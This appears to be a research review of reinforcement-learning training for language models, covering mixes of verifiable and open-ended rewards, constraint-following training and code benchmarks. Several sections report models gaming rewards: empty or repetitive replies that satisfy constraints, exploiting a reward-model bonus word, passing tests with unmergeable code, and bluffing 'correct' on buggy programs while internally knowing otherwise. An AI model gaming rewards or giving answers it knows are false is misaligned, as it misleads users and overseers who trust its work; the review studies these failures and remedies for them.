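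All the tasks had verifiable answers. In plain GRPO, the easier Countdown puzzles dominated training, while logic puzzles and pattern-completion puzzles lagged behind. On nine sets of puzzles, the new method raised accuracy on the worst set by 16 percentage points over plain GRPO. Average accuracy across all nine sets fell as the weakest tasks were given more weight.

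## Training on checkable and open-ended prompts together

Most of the tasks in the joint runs so far had a verifier, so those runs provide little evidence about goals that no program can score. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested such goals most directly in *Where and What to Reward?*, training the same model on mathematics alone, on conversation alone, and on both together.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

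Mathematics training and chat training usually differ both in their prompts and in how they score the responses. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters and no instruction training, and used three pools of 5,000 prompts:

- competition mathematics problems with reference answers
- web questions, mostly about science and engineering, also with reference answers
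- chat requests without reference answers, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong

The verifier for the web questions was a small language model. The reward model needed no reference answers, so it could score mathematics and web questions too. Every run in the table below used PPO, the same number of prompts and 60 rounds of training.

MATH500 tested mathematics with 500 problems that have exact answers. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard tested conversation. For both, another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, chose the better of two responses, one from the model being tested and one from an older version of GPT-4. The scores are the tested model's win rates in per cent, which AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for response length.

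| Prompts | Scorer | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half web, half chat | Verifier for web, reward model for chat | 77.6 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Verifier for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
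| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All three scores rose in every run, so there was no absolute decline. MATH500 ended between 77.6 and 81.0 across all prompts and scorers. With only 500 problems, each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The AlpacaEval scores differed much more. Training on mathematics with only a verifier left the model 31 points behind chat training, which is a large relative neglect.

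The scorer's effect is clearest when training on the web questions. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on these questions raised AlpacaEval by 12.7 points and Arena-Hard by 7.8, and changed no mathematics score by more than 1.5. When training on competition mathematics, the same replacement raised AlpacaEval by only 4.4 points and Arena-Hard by 1.6. Yin and colleagues suggest that the scorer matters more when good responses can differ in more than the final answer.

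They repeated four of the runs with an 8-billion-parameter model. Final MATH500 scores were between 79.2 and 82.4. AlpacaEval scores reached 32.5 and 35.6 in the two runs with verifiers, 39.1 in the run with the reward model on mathematics, and 63.6 in the run with chat. They trained no mixed runs at this size, so their evidence on joint training comes only from the smaller model. The runs were also short, at about three hours each on one eight-GPU machine, and did not involve long reasoning.

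### When a goal has no reward

Verifier-only training on mathematics raised a base model's AlpacaEval score by about 26 points, although nothing rewarded conversation. Much of the gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. Before training, a quarter of its Arena-Hard responses hit the length limit, compared with 3% afterwards. When Yin and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to answer requests, verifier-only training on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3.

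Other models that already had some instruction training gained nothing or got worse. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics alone, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 26.8 to 25.3. In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single tasks. Training on mathematics left the model's win rate in creative writing unchanged at 74.2%, but training on factual question answering, scored by matching answers to a reference, reduced it to 63.0%.

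Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, describe mathematically how a verifier favours the styles of response that most often lead to correct answers. In their simplified model,

new share of a style ∝ old share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × success rate],

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose a model asked to talk like a young child answers half the time in a child's voice, which gets 30% of problems right, and half the time in a plain voice, which gets 90% right. With β at 1, the plain voice's share rises from 50% to 63%. As β approaches zero, it rises to 75%.

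In one experiment, training with a verifier on school mathematics lowered a model's score for staying in character from 3.19 to 3.06. When each prompt also assigned the model a character, the score rose to 3.41, even though the reward still depended only on the answer. The differences are small, but they suggest that developers can sometimes protect an unrewarded quality by changing the prompts instead of finding a way to score it.

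Performance on checkable goals can also fall when training doesn't reward them. At Meta, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that chat training alone cut the MATH500 score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.4 to 35.0. *RLMR* (2025), which presents a method for training models in creative writing, reports a similar loss. Training with only a writing reward model raised writing quality slightly, from 6.14 to 6.35, but lowered accuracy on a benchmark of complex instructions from 74.8% to 68.4%. In Yin and colleagues' chat run, however, mathematics improved even though only 4.4% of the prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so the model had learned more than how to present an answer.

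### How much of the gap is dilution

Yin and colleagues' mixed run with two scorers reached 46.5 on AlpacaEval, 14.7 points less than the run on chat alone. Mathematics could have drawn optimization pressure away from conversation, but the model also had half as much chat practice, because half the prompts in the mixed run were mathematics problems. Each round of training used 1,024 responses, one per prompt, so the amount of chat practice can be counted. Yin and colleagues also trained on about 3,000 chat prompts to study the effect of more data, and that run happens to match the mixed runs in chat practice.

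| Run | Chat responses used in training | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone, 5,000 prompts | 60 × 1,024 = 61,440 | 61.2 |
| Chat alone, 3,000 prompts | 30 × 1,024 = 30,720 | 46.4 |
| Half mathematics with a verifier | 60 × 512 = 30,720 | 46.5 |
| Half mathematics with the reward model | 60 × 512 = 30,720 | 54.0 |

With the same amount of chat training, the model did equally well with and without the verified mathematics, so dilution can explain the whole gap. The 5,000-prompt chat run supports this, because it had reached only 45.1 two-thirds of the way through, after about 41,000 chat responses. The comparison is inexact because the mixed run had twice as many rounds of training, and each figure comes from a single run.

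The last row shows that the mathematics half could have improved conversation more. AlpacaEval was 7.5 points higher when the reward model scored both halves than when the verifier scored mathematics. (A second run with a different random seed scored 52.5, which would make the difference 6.0.) The verifier doesn't seem to have harmed conversation, but it doesn't score how well an answer is explained, so it gave the model no extra training in explanation.

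There are reasons not to put much weight on the 7.5-point difference. The Arena-Hard scores are nearly the same, at 76.3 and 76.6. In the run with two scorers, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's, and the choice of divisor affects how much the chat half counts. Switching to a smaller reward model in the chat-only run was enough to lower AlpacaEval by 7 to 8 points, though Arena-Hard rose slightly. The web comparison is stronger evidence that the scorer matters, because both chat benchmarks show the same pattern and each run used a single scorer, so no scores had to be rescaled.

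Bhaskar and colleagues' results also fit dilution. They trained for 120 steps on chat, on mathematics, or on batches that alternated between the two, so the mixed run had 60 steps of each. In the version of the model that answers without thinking first, the mixed run produced 99% of the MATH500 gain from training on mathematics alone, but only 49% of the AlpacaEval gain from training on chat alone. On WildBench, another chat benchmark, it produced 90% of the chat-only gain. Evidently, 60 steps of mathematics were enough for nearly all of the gain on MATH500, while AlpacaEval scores would have kept improving with more chat training.

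The same happened in Yin and colleagues' chat-only runs. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 prompts raised MATH500 only from 76.4 to 79.2, but it raised AlpacaEval from 34.8 to 61.2. An equal split holds back a goal more when that goal is still improving as prompts are added, whether or not a program can check it.

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the effect of measurability directly by replacing the reward model for open-ended requests with rules. A language model extracts keywords from good reference answers and writes short programs that check style, such as length and layout. During training, the reward depends on whether a response contains the keywords in the right order and passes the style checks. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 open-ended prompts averaged 31.1 on open-ended benchmarks with the rules and 28.8 with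 a reward model.

When they replaced half of these prompts with verified mathematics, the average for the open-ended goal fell by 0.4 points to 30.7 with the rule-based reward, and by 0.6 points to 28.2 with the reward model. If optimization pressure moved towards the reward that is easier to check, the loss should have been clearly larger with the reward model. However, the rules may not track quality more reliably than the reward model, and differences this small could easily be chance.

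The next table compares training on one kind of task with joint training in all five studies. The checkable goal is mathematics in every study. The open-ended goal is creative writing in Li and colleagues' study, an average of five benchmarks in Jiang and colleagues', and AlpacaEval in the other three.

| Study | Open-ended training in the joint run | Mathematics, alone and joint | Open-ended goal, alone and joint |
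|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Half as much | 79.8 and 81.0 | 61.2 and 46.5 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Half as much | 21.5 and 21.4 | 46.7 and 36.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Half as much | 51.9 and 51.9 | 31.1 and 30.7 |
| Li and colleagues | The same | 56.9 and 54.8 | 78.3 and 83.0 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | More | 58.7 and 57.3 | 62.8 and 65.6 |

The open-ended goal did worse in joint training only when its training was cut in half. Li and colleagues kept every task's full dataset in their joint run, and writing did better than when they trained it alone. Creative writing also did slightly better in Ding and colleagues' joint run. In Li and colleagues' run, the checkable tasks (mathematics, programming and question answering) each scored 2 to 4 points lower than in separate training, and mathematics finished slightly below its starting score of 55.5.

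Lanchantin and colleagues' joint run also beat their chat-only run, but it used 50,000 chat prompts rather than 1,000, which may explain the improvement. They suggest a different reason. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard include some mathematics and programming requests, so in their view a model trained only with a reward model misses something those benchmarks test.

### The order of the stages

Developers can also train on one kind of task after the other. Yin and colleagues tried both orders, mathematics first and chat first, as did Lanchantin and colleagues.

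| Study | Order | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 48.8 |
| Yin and colleagues | Chat, then mathematics | 80.4 | 52.2 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |

In Yin and colleagues' runs, both orders scored well below chat alone (61.2) on AlpacaEval. Dilution can't explain the gap, because each stage was as long as a whole run in the earlier comparison. This is the best sign in their data that training on verified mathematics can limit conversational performance. But the gap doesn't appear on Arena-Hard, where the two orders scored 80.3 and 80.2 and chat alone scored 79.4. When the second stage used verified web questions instead of mathematics, the AlpacaEval score was almost unchanged at 60.4.

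In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, a second stage of training on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.8 to 71.9. A second stage of training on chat lowered the mathematics score from 58.7 to 33.3, below the 47.4 the model had started with. They noticed that responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Their chat stages were much longer than Yin and colleagues', and they used a different training algorithm, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Training on mathematics and chat together avoided the drop, presumably because every batch still included rewards for correct answers.

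Li and colleagues tried to predict the best order of their four tasks from how training on each affected the others. Training on question answering had cut the writing score by 15%, while training on writing had left question answering 1% higher. It therefore makes sense to put question answering first, because the later writing stage can repair the damage and does little harm itself. Applied to all four tasks, this reasoning gave the order programming, mathematics, question answering, writing. The resulting model beat the joint run on every task, with 60.4 in mathematics compared with 54.8, and 84.2 in writing compared with 83.0. (The writing score varies by about 2 points between repeated measurements.)

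They also found a mechanism that works even between unrelated tasks. Training on mathematics and programming made the model's choice of words more predictable on every task, and training on writing made it less so. To test whether this mattered, they trained on single tasks at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.1 raised the writing score from 78.3 to 82.5, and raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 cut the question-answering score from 51.4 to 13.9. A model that mathematics has already made more predictable may therefore learn writing more easily, while one that has just been trained on writing may have more difficulty learning exact answers.

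### What the chat scores stand for

Language models judged all these chat results, and most of the training used a reward model. Both are proxies for human preferences. Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as a second judge for three of their runs. Gemini also scored chat training above verifier-only mathematics on AlpacaEval, but by 13 points instead of 31. It did not assess the mixed runs, so the comparisons between them rely on one judge. Longer responses and heavier formatting don't explain chat training's lead, which was still about 14 points on Arena-Hard after a statistical adjustment for both.

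Bhaskar and colleagues showed how readily a model exploits a flaw in its reward model. They added a bonus to the score of any response that contained the word "absolutely". At most 3% of responses contained it at the start, and at least 95% did after 100 steps. Even without the bonus, chat training made the model more likely to praise its own answers, for example by calling them comprehensive.

They also ran a small blind human evaluation, which can serve as an audit measure. The non-thinking version of their chat-trained 8-billion-parameter model had beaten Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by 46.7 to 42.0 on AlpacaEval and by 33.2 to 16.3 on WildBench, but Llama won 60% of the comparisons in the human evaluation. With only 50 requests, this could be chance, but it suggests that some of the gain from chat training was score inflation. If so, the AlpacaEval scores also overstate how much real quality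 a model loses when mathematics replaces half its chat training.

### How production recipes divide the work

Companies that train models for general use rarely mix checkable and open-ended prompts in a single run. Li and colleagues describe how Alibaba gave Qwen3 reasoning training first and general training later, while Cohere built Command A by training separate experts, merging them and finishing with a preference-based stage.

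*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Amazon trained a model with 106 billion parameters. The model first learns to imitate 9 million example conversations. General chat makes up 12% of the tokens it trains on, while mathematics, programming and coding agents together make up 65%. The model then goes through seven stages of reinforcement learning: mathematical and scientific reasoning, programming, instruction following, three kinds of work with software tools, and finally human preferences. Only the last stage is mainly meant to improve open-ended quality.

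Chang and colleagues chose this order largely because of how easily a model can game each reward. Putting the preference reward last shortens "the time a gameable reward is under optimization pressure". They put instruction following early, even though a language model judges it, because they saw little room for gaming there. In this case, the reliability of the measures influenced where optimization pressure went because the developers planned around it, before any rewards could compete within a run.

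The finished model beats the official version trained by the base model's developer on every reported benchmark except creative writing. Its creative writing win rate was 38.6% before the preference stage and 53.0% after it, compared with 60.3% for the official version. The paper doesn't report creative writing scores from before the other reinforcement learning stages, so the earlier training may have lowered the score or just not raised it. The second chat stage in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs lowered mathematics performance, but the preference stage here did not. The model scored 88.0 on the 2025 AIME competition after the reasoning stage and 88.3 at the end.

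Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on experience instead of full controlled comparisons. Yin and colleagues' web results suggest a comparison worth making, in which a reward model also scores some of the checkable prompts. That might improve conversation without taking training time from mathematics, but it would expose the model to a gameable reward for much longer, which the order of the stages is meant to avoid.

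## Checkable instructions and the quality of the answer

A single request can contain both a checkable and an uncheckable goal. Someone who asks for an explanation of relativity in under 200 words wants it to be both short and good, but a program can count the words and can't check whether the explanation is good. Tests of "verifiable instruction following" score only the checkable goals.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced one of these tests, IFBench, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They took requests that people had sent to chatbots and added one or two constraints to each, such as mentioning a minimum number of different people's names or writing two statements for every question. A short program checks each constraint, but nothing checks whether the reply answers the request.

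A useless reply can therefore get full marks. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When asked a question without a constraint, the model wrote a proper explanation, which three AI judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the same prompt also told it to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges gave this reply 2.00 because it met the constraint but explained nothing.

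Yoon and colleagues tested a range of leading models in this way. All of them answered well without a constraint and worse with one. Quality fell most in the models that satisfied the most constraints. Even so, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint score alone.

### Training on the constraints alone

Training experiments can show what makes answers worse because they compare the same model before and after training, whereas these models differ from one another in many ways. Pyatkin and colleagues used the constraint checks as the reward when training Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. AlpacaEval's requests have no appended constraints, so the model's answers got worse even in ordinary conversation. In one extreme case,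 a model trained this way answered a problem about the price of flowers by repeating the required keywords over and over.

Yoon and colleagues ran the same kind of training in five settings. They used two small Qwen3 models, each with and without thinking before answering, and Tülu 3. The training set had about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each, and the reward was the share of constraints a response satisfied. The table shows averages over the five settings, including results for CALIF, the researchers' remedy.

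| | Constraint satisfaction, per cent | Answer quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

With only the verifier, quality, which was not measured in training, fell in absolute terms in all five settings. In Yin and colleagues' runs, by contrast, training a base model with a verifier on mathematics raised its chat scores.

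The likely reason for the difference is that short, empty replies easily satisfy many constraints. One prompt asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a reasonable explanation that met the constraint. After verifier-only training, its whole reply was "config". The smallest model's average reply shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Constraints on individual words, which had been hardest for the models, showed the largest gain in satisfaction and the largest loss of quality. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, satisfying the constraints and giving a good answer had become substitutes.

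Some loss of quality might be unavoidable, since an explanation that obeys an awkward rule will often be worse than one that doesn't. Yoon and colleagues checked this by looking at prompts where the model satisfied the constraints both before and after training. Quality still fell by 1.26 points on these prompts, compared with 2.05 points on prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterwards. Much of the decline therefore came on prompts where the model already had a better answer that met the constraints, although the shorter replies may have met them more reliably.

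### OLMo 3 and mixed training

Companies don't usually train a model on constraints alone. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models, describes a more typical training mixture for the family's reasoning models.

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 30,186 | 1 if the response satisfies every constraint, otherwise 0 |
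| Mathematics | 30,186 | 1 if the answer matches the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Programming | 23,110 | Based on test cases |
| General chat | 21,387 | A language model's rating from 0 to 1 |

Yoon and colleagues compared three OLMo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning. All three satisfied more constraints afterwards but gave worse answers to IFBench's requests, even though the training also included other tasks.

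Replies in ordinary conversation did not get worse in the same way. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning raised IFBench from 28.3 to 41.6 and AlpacaEval from 50.6 to 52.1. One explanation is that the judged chat prompts kept replies to ordinary requests from getting worse, while the constraint prompts still gave no reward for answer quality. If so, adding open-ended prompts to the mixture isn't enough, and the developer also has to reward quality on the constraint prompts. But nobody trained an Olmo 3 model on the same mixture without the constraints, so mathematics or programming may also have contributed to the decline.

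### Adding a reward for the answer

Pyatkin and colleagues tried rewarding quality directly. If a response satisfied a constraint, they added 1 to its reward when a reward model scored it above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 when it didn't. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30, less than 5 points above where it had started. This method also requires running a second model throughout training.

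CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, uses a copy of the original model instead, which standard GRPO already keeps to penalize drift. The idea is that a reply that ignores the request would be a surprising reply to that request. Yoon and colleagues start from Bayes' rule:

p(response given request and constraint) ∝ p(constraint given response and request) × p(response given request)

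The verifier is a proxy for the first factor on the right and omits the second. To estimate the second, the researchers give the original model the request without its constraint, compute the probability it assigns to each token of the response, and average the logarithms of these probabilities. Training with only the verifier lowered this average for the smallest model's responses from −1.50, a typical probability of about 22% per token, to −5.91, or about 0.3%.

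Adding a bonus that grows with likelihood, the obvious remedy, made the answers even worse. A language model assigns a higher probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times, so a reply can become more probable by repeating itself. With this bonus, the smallest model's average log-likelihood rose to −0.68, or about 51% per token, and its replies grew to 1,677 tokens. Only 18% of the two-token sequences in them were distinct, down from 71%. Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, slightly below the 2.16 that the model reached with no bonus.

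CALIF avoids this by rewarding likelihood only within a band:

1. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone.
2. It calculates the likelihood of both responses as replies to the request alone. The likelihood of the response written with the constraints becomes the floor of the band, and that of the other response becomes the ceiling.
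3. During training, a new response whose likelihood falls within the band earns its verifier reward plus a bonus of 0.1, provided it satisfies at least one constraint.
4. Below the floor, a response earns only its verifier reward. Above the ceiling, it earns nothing, even if it satisfies every constraint.

(If the floor turns out to be higher than the ceiling, there is no bonus, and the cut-off stays at the ceiling.)

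Suppose the band for the five-numbers question runs from −1.8 to −0.9.

| Response | Likelihood | Verifier only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation with five numbers | −1.2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Five numbers and nothing else | −5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Five numbers and one phrase repeated many times | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Good explanation with six numbers | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The bare list of numbers still earns almost as much reward as the good explanation, and more than the explanation with six numbers. But GRPO's normalization can give the small bonus a large effect. If all eight responses in a group satisfy the constraint and four also earn the bonus, normalization turns the 0.1 difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1. This may be why CALIF kept quality at about its original level with every bonus Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

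Both limits help maintain quality. In the smallest model, the full method scored 4.01 for quality. Removing the floor brought the score back down to 2.16, and removing the ceiling lowered it to 3.51.

### What CALIF gives up

Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.7 points, less than half the 18.0-point gain from verifier-only training. The models still broke at least one constraint in about two-thirds of their replies. Some of the lost gain had little value, because it came from replies like "config". Strengthening the penalty for drift sacrifices even more of the gain. When Yoon and colleagues made that penalty strong enough to keep the smallest model's quality at 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2 to 23.0, whereas CALIF raised it to 28.8.

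CALIF also depends on the original model. The band rewards replies about as likely as the model's earlier ones, so it can protect good answers but gives little guidance on improving bad ones.

Yoon and colleagues also replaced the band with ratings from a language model, paying the same bonus to responses that scored above average.

| Model | Source of the bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Answer quality |
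|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 | The original model's ratings | 28.1 | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 | A stronger model's ratings | 26.9 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | CALIF | 43.3 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | The original model's ratings | 39.3 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | A stronger model's ratings | 41.0 | 5.32 |

The quality scores are somewhat biased in favour of the ratings, because the judge that produced them had the same instructions as the judges in training. Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model's ratings of its own answers were enough to keep quality well above the average for verifier-only training. Since none of these signals measures quality reliably, this suggests that answers got worse because the reward left quality out, and that even a rough measure of quality can prevent most of the decline. If so, measurability matters mainly in choosing what to reward,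 as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

### How far to trust the judges

A single AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the answers in all these training runs, and Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings. The judge reads the request without its constraint, so it may mark a reply down for an oddity that the constraint required. It is also instructed to reward depth, which puts short replies at a disadvantage. But it doesn't always score longer replies higher, since the repetitive replies of 1,677 tokens got the lowest scores.

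As a check, the researchers showed the judge pairs of replies, one from CALIF and one from verifier-only training, in both orders. CALIF won 1,065 of the 1,500 comparisons, lost 222 and tied the rest. Using both orders rules out a preference for whichever reply comes first, but not the judge's other possible biases. On three further benchmarks, which break instruction following into more specific criteria, CALIF beat the original models on 40 of 45 scores and verifier-only training beat them on 14.

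Pyatkin and colleagues had used a different judge, GPT-4.1, and it also preferred the original model's answers to those from constraint training. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it needs no judge. It uses trap instructions that can be met with a known shortcut, and fixed rules to detect that shortcut. One trap asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets and shows the word "title" in brackets as a pattern. A model that copies the pattern passes the format check without writing a title.

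When Guo and colleagues trained a model using only scripts as verifiers, the share of traps it fell for peaked at 66%. They report a rate of 7.6% when a language model also checked whether each response did what the user wanted. The traps cover only four kinds of shortcut, so these rates don't show how often ordinary replies fail. Guo and colleagues also found that the model took slightly fewer shortcuts when they added a language model's criteria to the scripts. This suggests that the scripts, which are the easier reward to check, may also be easier to exploit than the criteria.

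Together with the one-word replies, this makes it very likely that constraint training harmed the answers. The size of the harm is much less certain, because a drop of 1.55 points on an AI judge's scale doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in quality for a human reader.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming offers a similar comparison with human judges. Automated tests can check code, but the people who maintain a project also want it to be readable, to follow the project's conventions and to leave everything else working. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the two standards. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects with automated tests. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without being told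 who or what had written them.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68 to account for this. After this adjustment, the approval rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

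The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, which is hard to test for. Other changes broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem, and better tests might have caught these. Part of the gap therefore comes from incomplete tests.

This comparison shows a gap between a measure and a goal, but it does not show that training caused the gap. METR compared two verdicts on the same finished code, and did not test any model before and after training on automated tests. An agent that had never trained on such tests might show the same gap. If training were steadily widening the gap, newer models should have a wider one. Test scores rose faster than approval, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this is weak, and the difference shrinks to a statistically insignificant 4.1 points when METR counts only the best models of their time. METR also found that the main improvement from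 Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had a worse result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of a set of harder problems, but METR's own reviewers found none of the changes they examined ready to accept. The two results aren't directly comparable because the human solutions averaged over 500 lines of code for the earlier problems and about 17 for the newer sample.

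The agents in the 2026 comparison had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after review. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different for current agents.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers often write a test to confirm one particular change, and that such a test may reject a different but equally valid solution. METR looked for this in a small sample of failed changes and found it in only one of 27 problems.

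## Rewards that pay for a claim no program can check

Constraint training pulled models towards what a program could check. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study training that pulls a model away from the answer a program can check.

Bottman and Oblomkov's main example is a model that judges whether a program contains a bug. If the model answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and running the program shows whether the counterexample works. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. If the developer rewards "correct" anyway, the model also gets that reward when it calls a buggy program correct and the tests miss the bug. They call this a bluff. The model always gets the reward for a bluff, but it gets one for an honest attempt only if the counterexample works.

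### The break-even point

Let b be the pay for "correct", r the pay for "buggy" with a working counterexample, and p the share of the model's counterexamples that work. On a buggy program, a bluff earns b and an honest attempt earns p·r on average. Bottman and Oblomkov train with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a group of n responses, of which k are bluffs and the rest are attempts, the average advantages are

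bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − p·r)

attempt: k/n × (p·r − b)

Training therefore favours honest attempts when p·r/b, the reward ratio, is greater than 1. Suppose p is 0.7, b is 1, and half the responses in each group are bluffs.

| Pay for a working counterexample, r | Pay ratio | Advantage of a bluff | Advantage of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.84 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| 1.6 | 1.12 | −0.06 | +0.06 |

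In the first row, the reward for a proven bug is 20% higher than the reward for an unproven "correct", but training still teaches the model to bluff. The two options have the same expected reward when r is about 1.43.

### The pull from programs that really are correct

The training set also contains programs without bugs. On these, "correct" is the right answer and "buggy" earns nothing, so training pushes the model towards "correct". Because the same parameters produce every answer, this also makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct. Honest answers become more common only if

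p·r/b > 1 + κ,

where κ measures this extra pull. (In this condition, p gives more weight to programs on which the model still wavers.) For the programming task,

κ = s × (sum of h(1 − h) over correct programs) / (sum of h(1 − h) over buggy programs).

Here h is the probability that the model answers "buggy", and s is how strongly an update on a correct program moves the model's answer on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program. A program adds 0.25 to its sum if the model is equally likely to give either answer, and nothing if the model always gives the same answer.

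With 100 programs of each kind, a model that is undecided on all of them, and s equal to 1, both sums are 25. κ is then 1, and the pay ratio must be above 2 for honesty to rise. Once the model calls correct programs correct 95% of the time, their sum falls to 4.75, and κ falls to 0.19 if the model is still undecided on the buggy ones. With a pay ratio of 1.5, the model should therefore bluff more at first and become more honest later, provided it still makes some honest attempts by then.

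### Training on both sides of the break-even point

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Besides the programming task, they used logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. To imitate the programming task, they rewarded the answer "it follows" even without a valid proof, but rewarded "it doesn't follow" only if the model also gave a valid list of everything that does follow. A third task, school mathematics, let the model answer "I don't know".

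Honesty here means how often the model gave the honest answer when it could have bluffed. A run survived if this share was at least 60% at the end and collapsed if it was at most 20%. The reward ratios in the table use each model's success rate before reinforcement learning.

| Task | Success rate, p | Nearest ratio where all runs collapsed | Nearest ratio where all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
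| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, although many of these results come from a single run. The gap is wide for programs because κ was close to 1 in both models. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the two models identified fell to 0% and 7%, then recovered to 39% and 49% by the time training stopped.

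The collapsed models apparently still represented whether a statement follows. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations of the two-step logic model. In ten models that later collapsed, the classifier still scored a statement that follows above one that doesn't in 92% to 99% of random pairs. Training had changed the models' answers much more than the information in their activations.

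### Random pay instead of a check

If measurability itself attracts optimization pressure, replacing a reliable reward with a random one of the same average size should make the model give the honest answer less often. Bottman and Oblomkov ran this comparison on the logic puzzles. In their "lottery", the answer "it doesn't follow" earned a reward of r with a probability equal to the model's original success rate, whether or not the accompanying list was valid.

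Above the break-even point, the model mostly stayed honest without a check. At a reward ratio of 1.07, it gave the honest answer 87% of the time with the lottery, compared with 94% and 96% in two runs with the checker. At a ratio of 3, it gave the honest answer 100% of the time with either.

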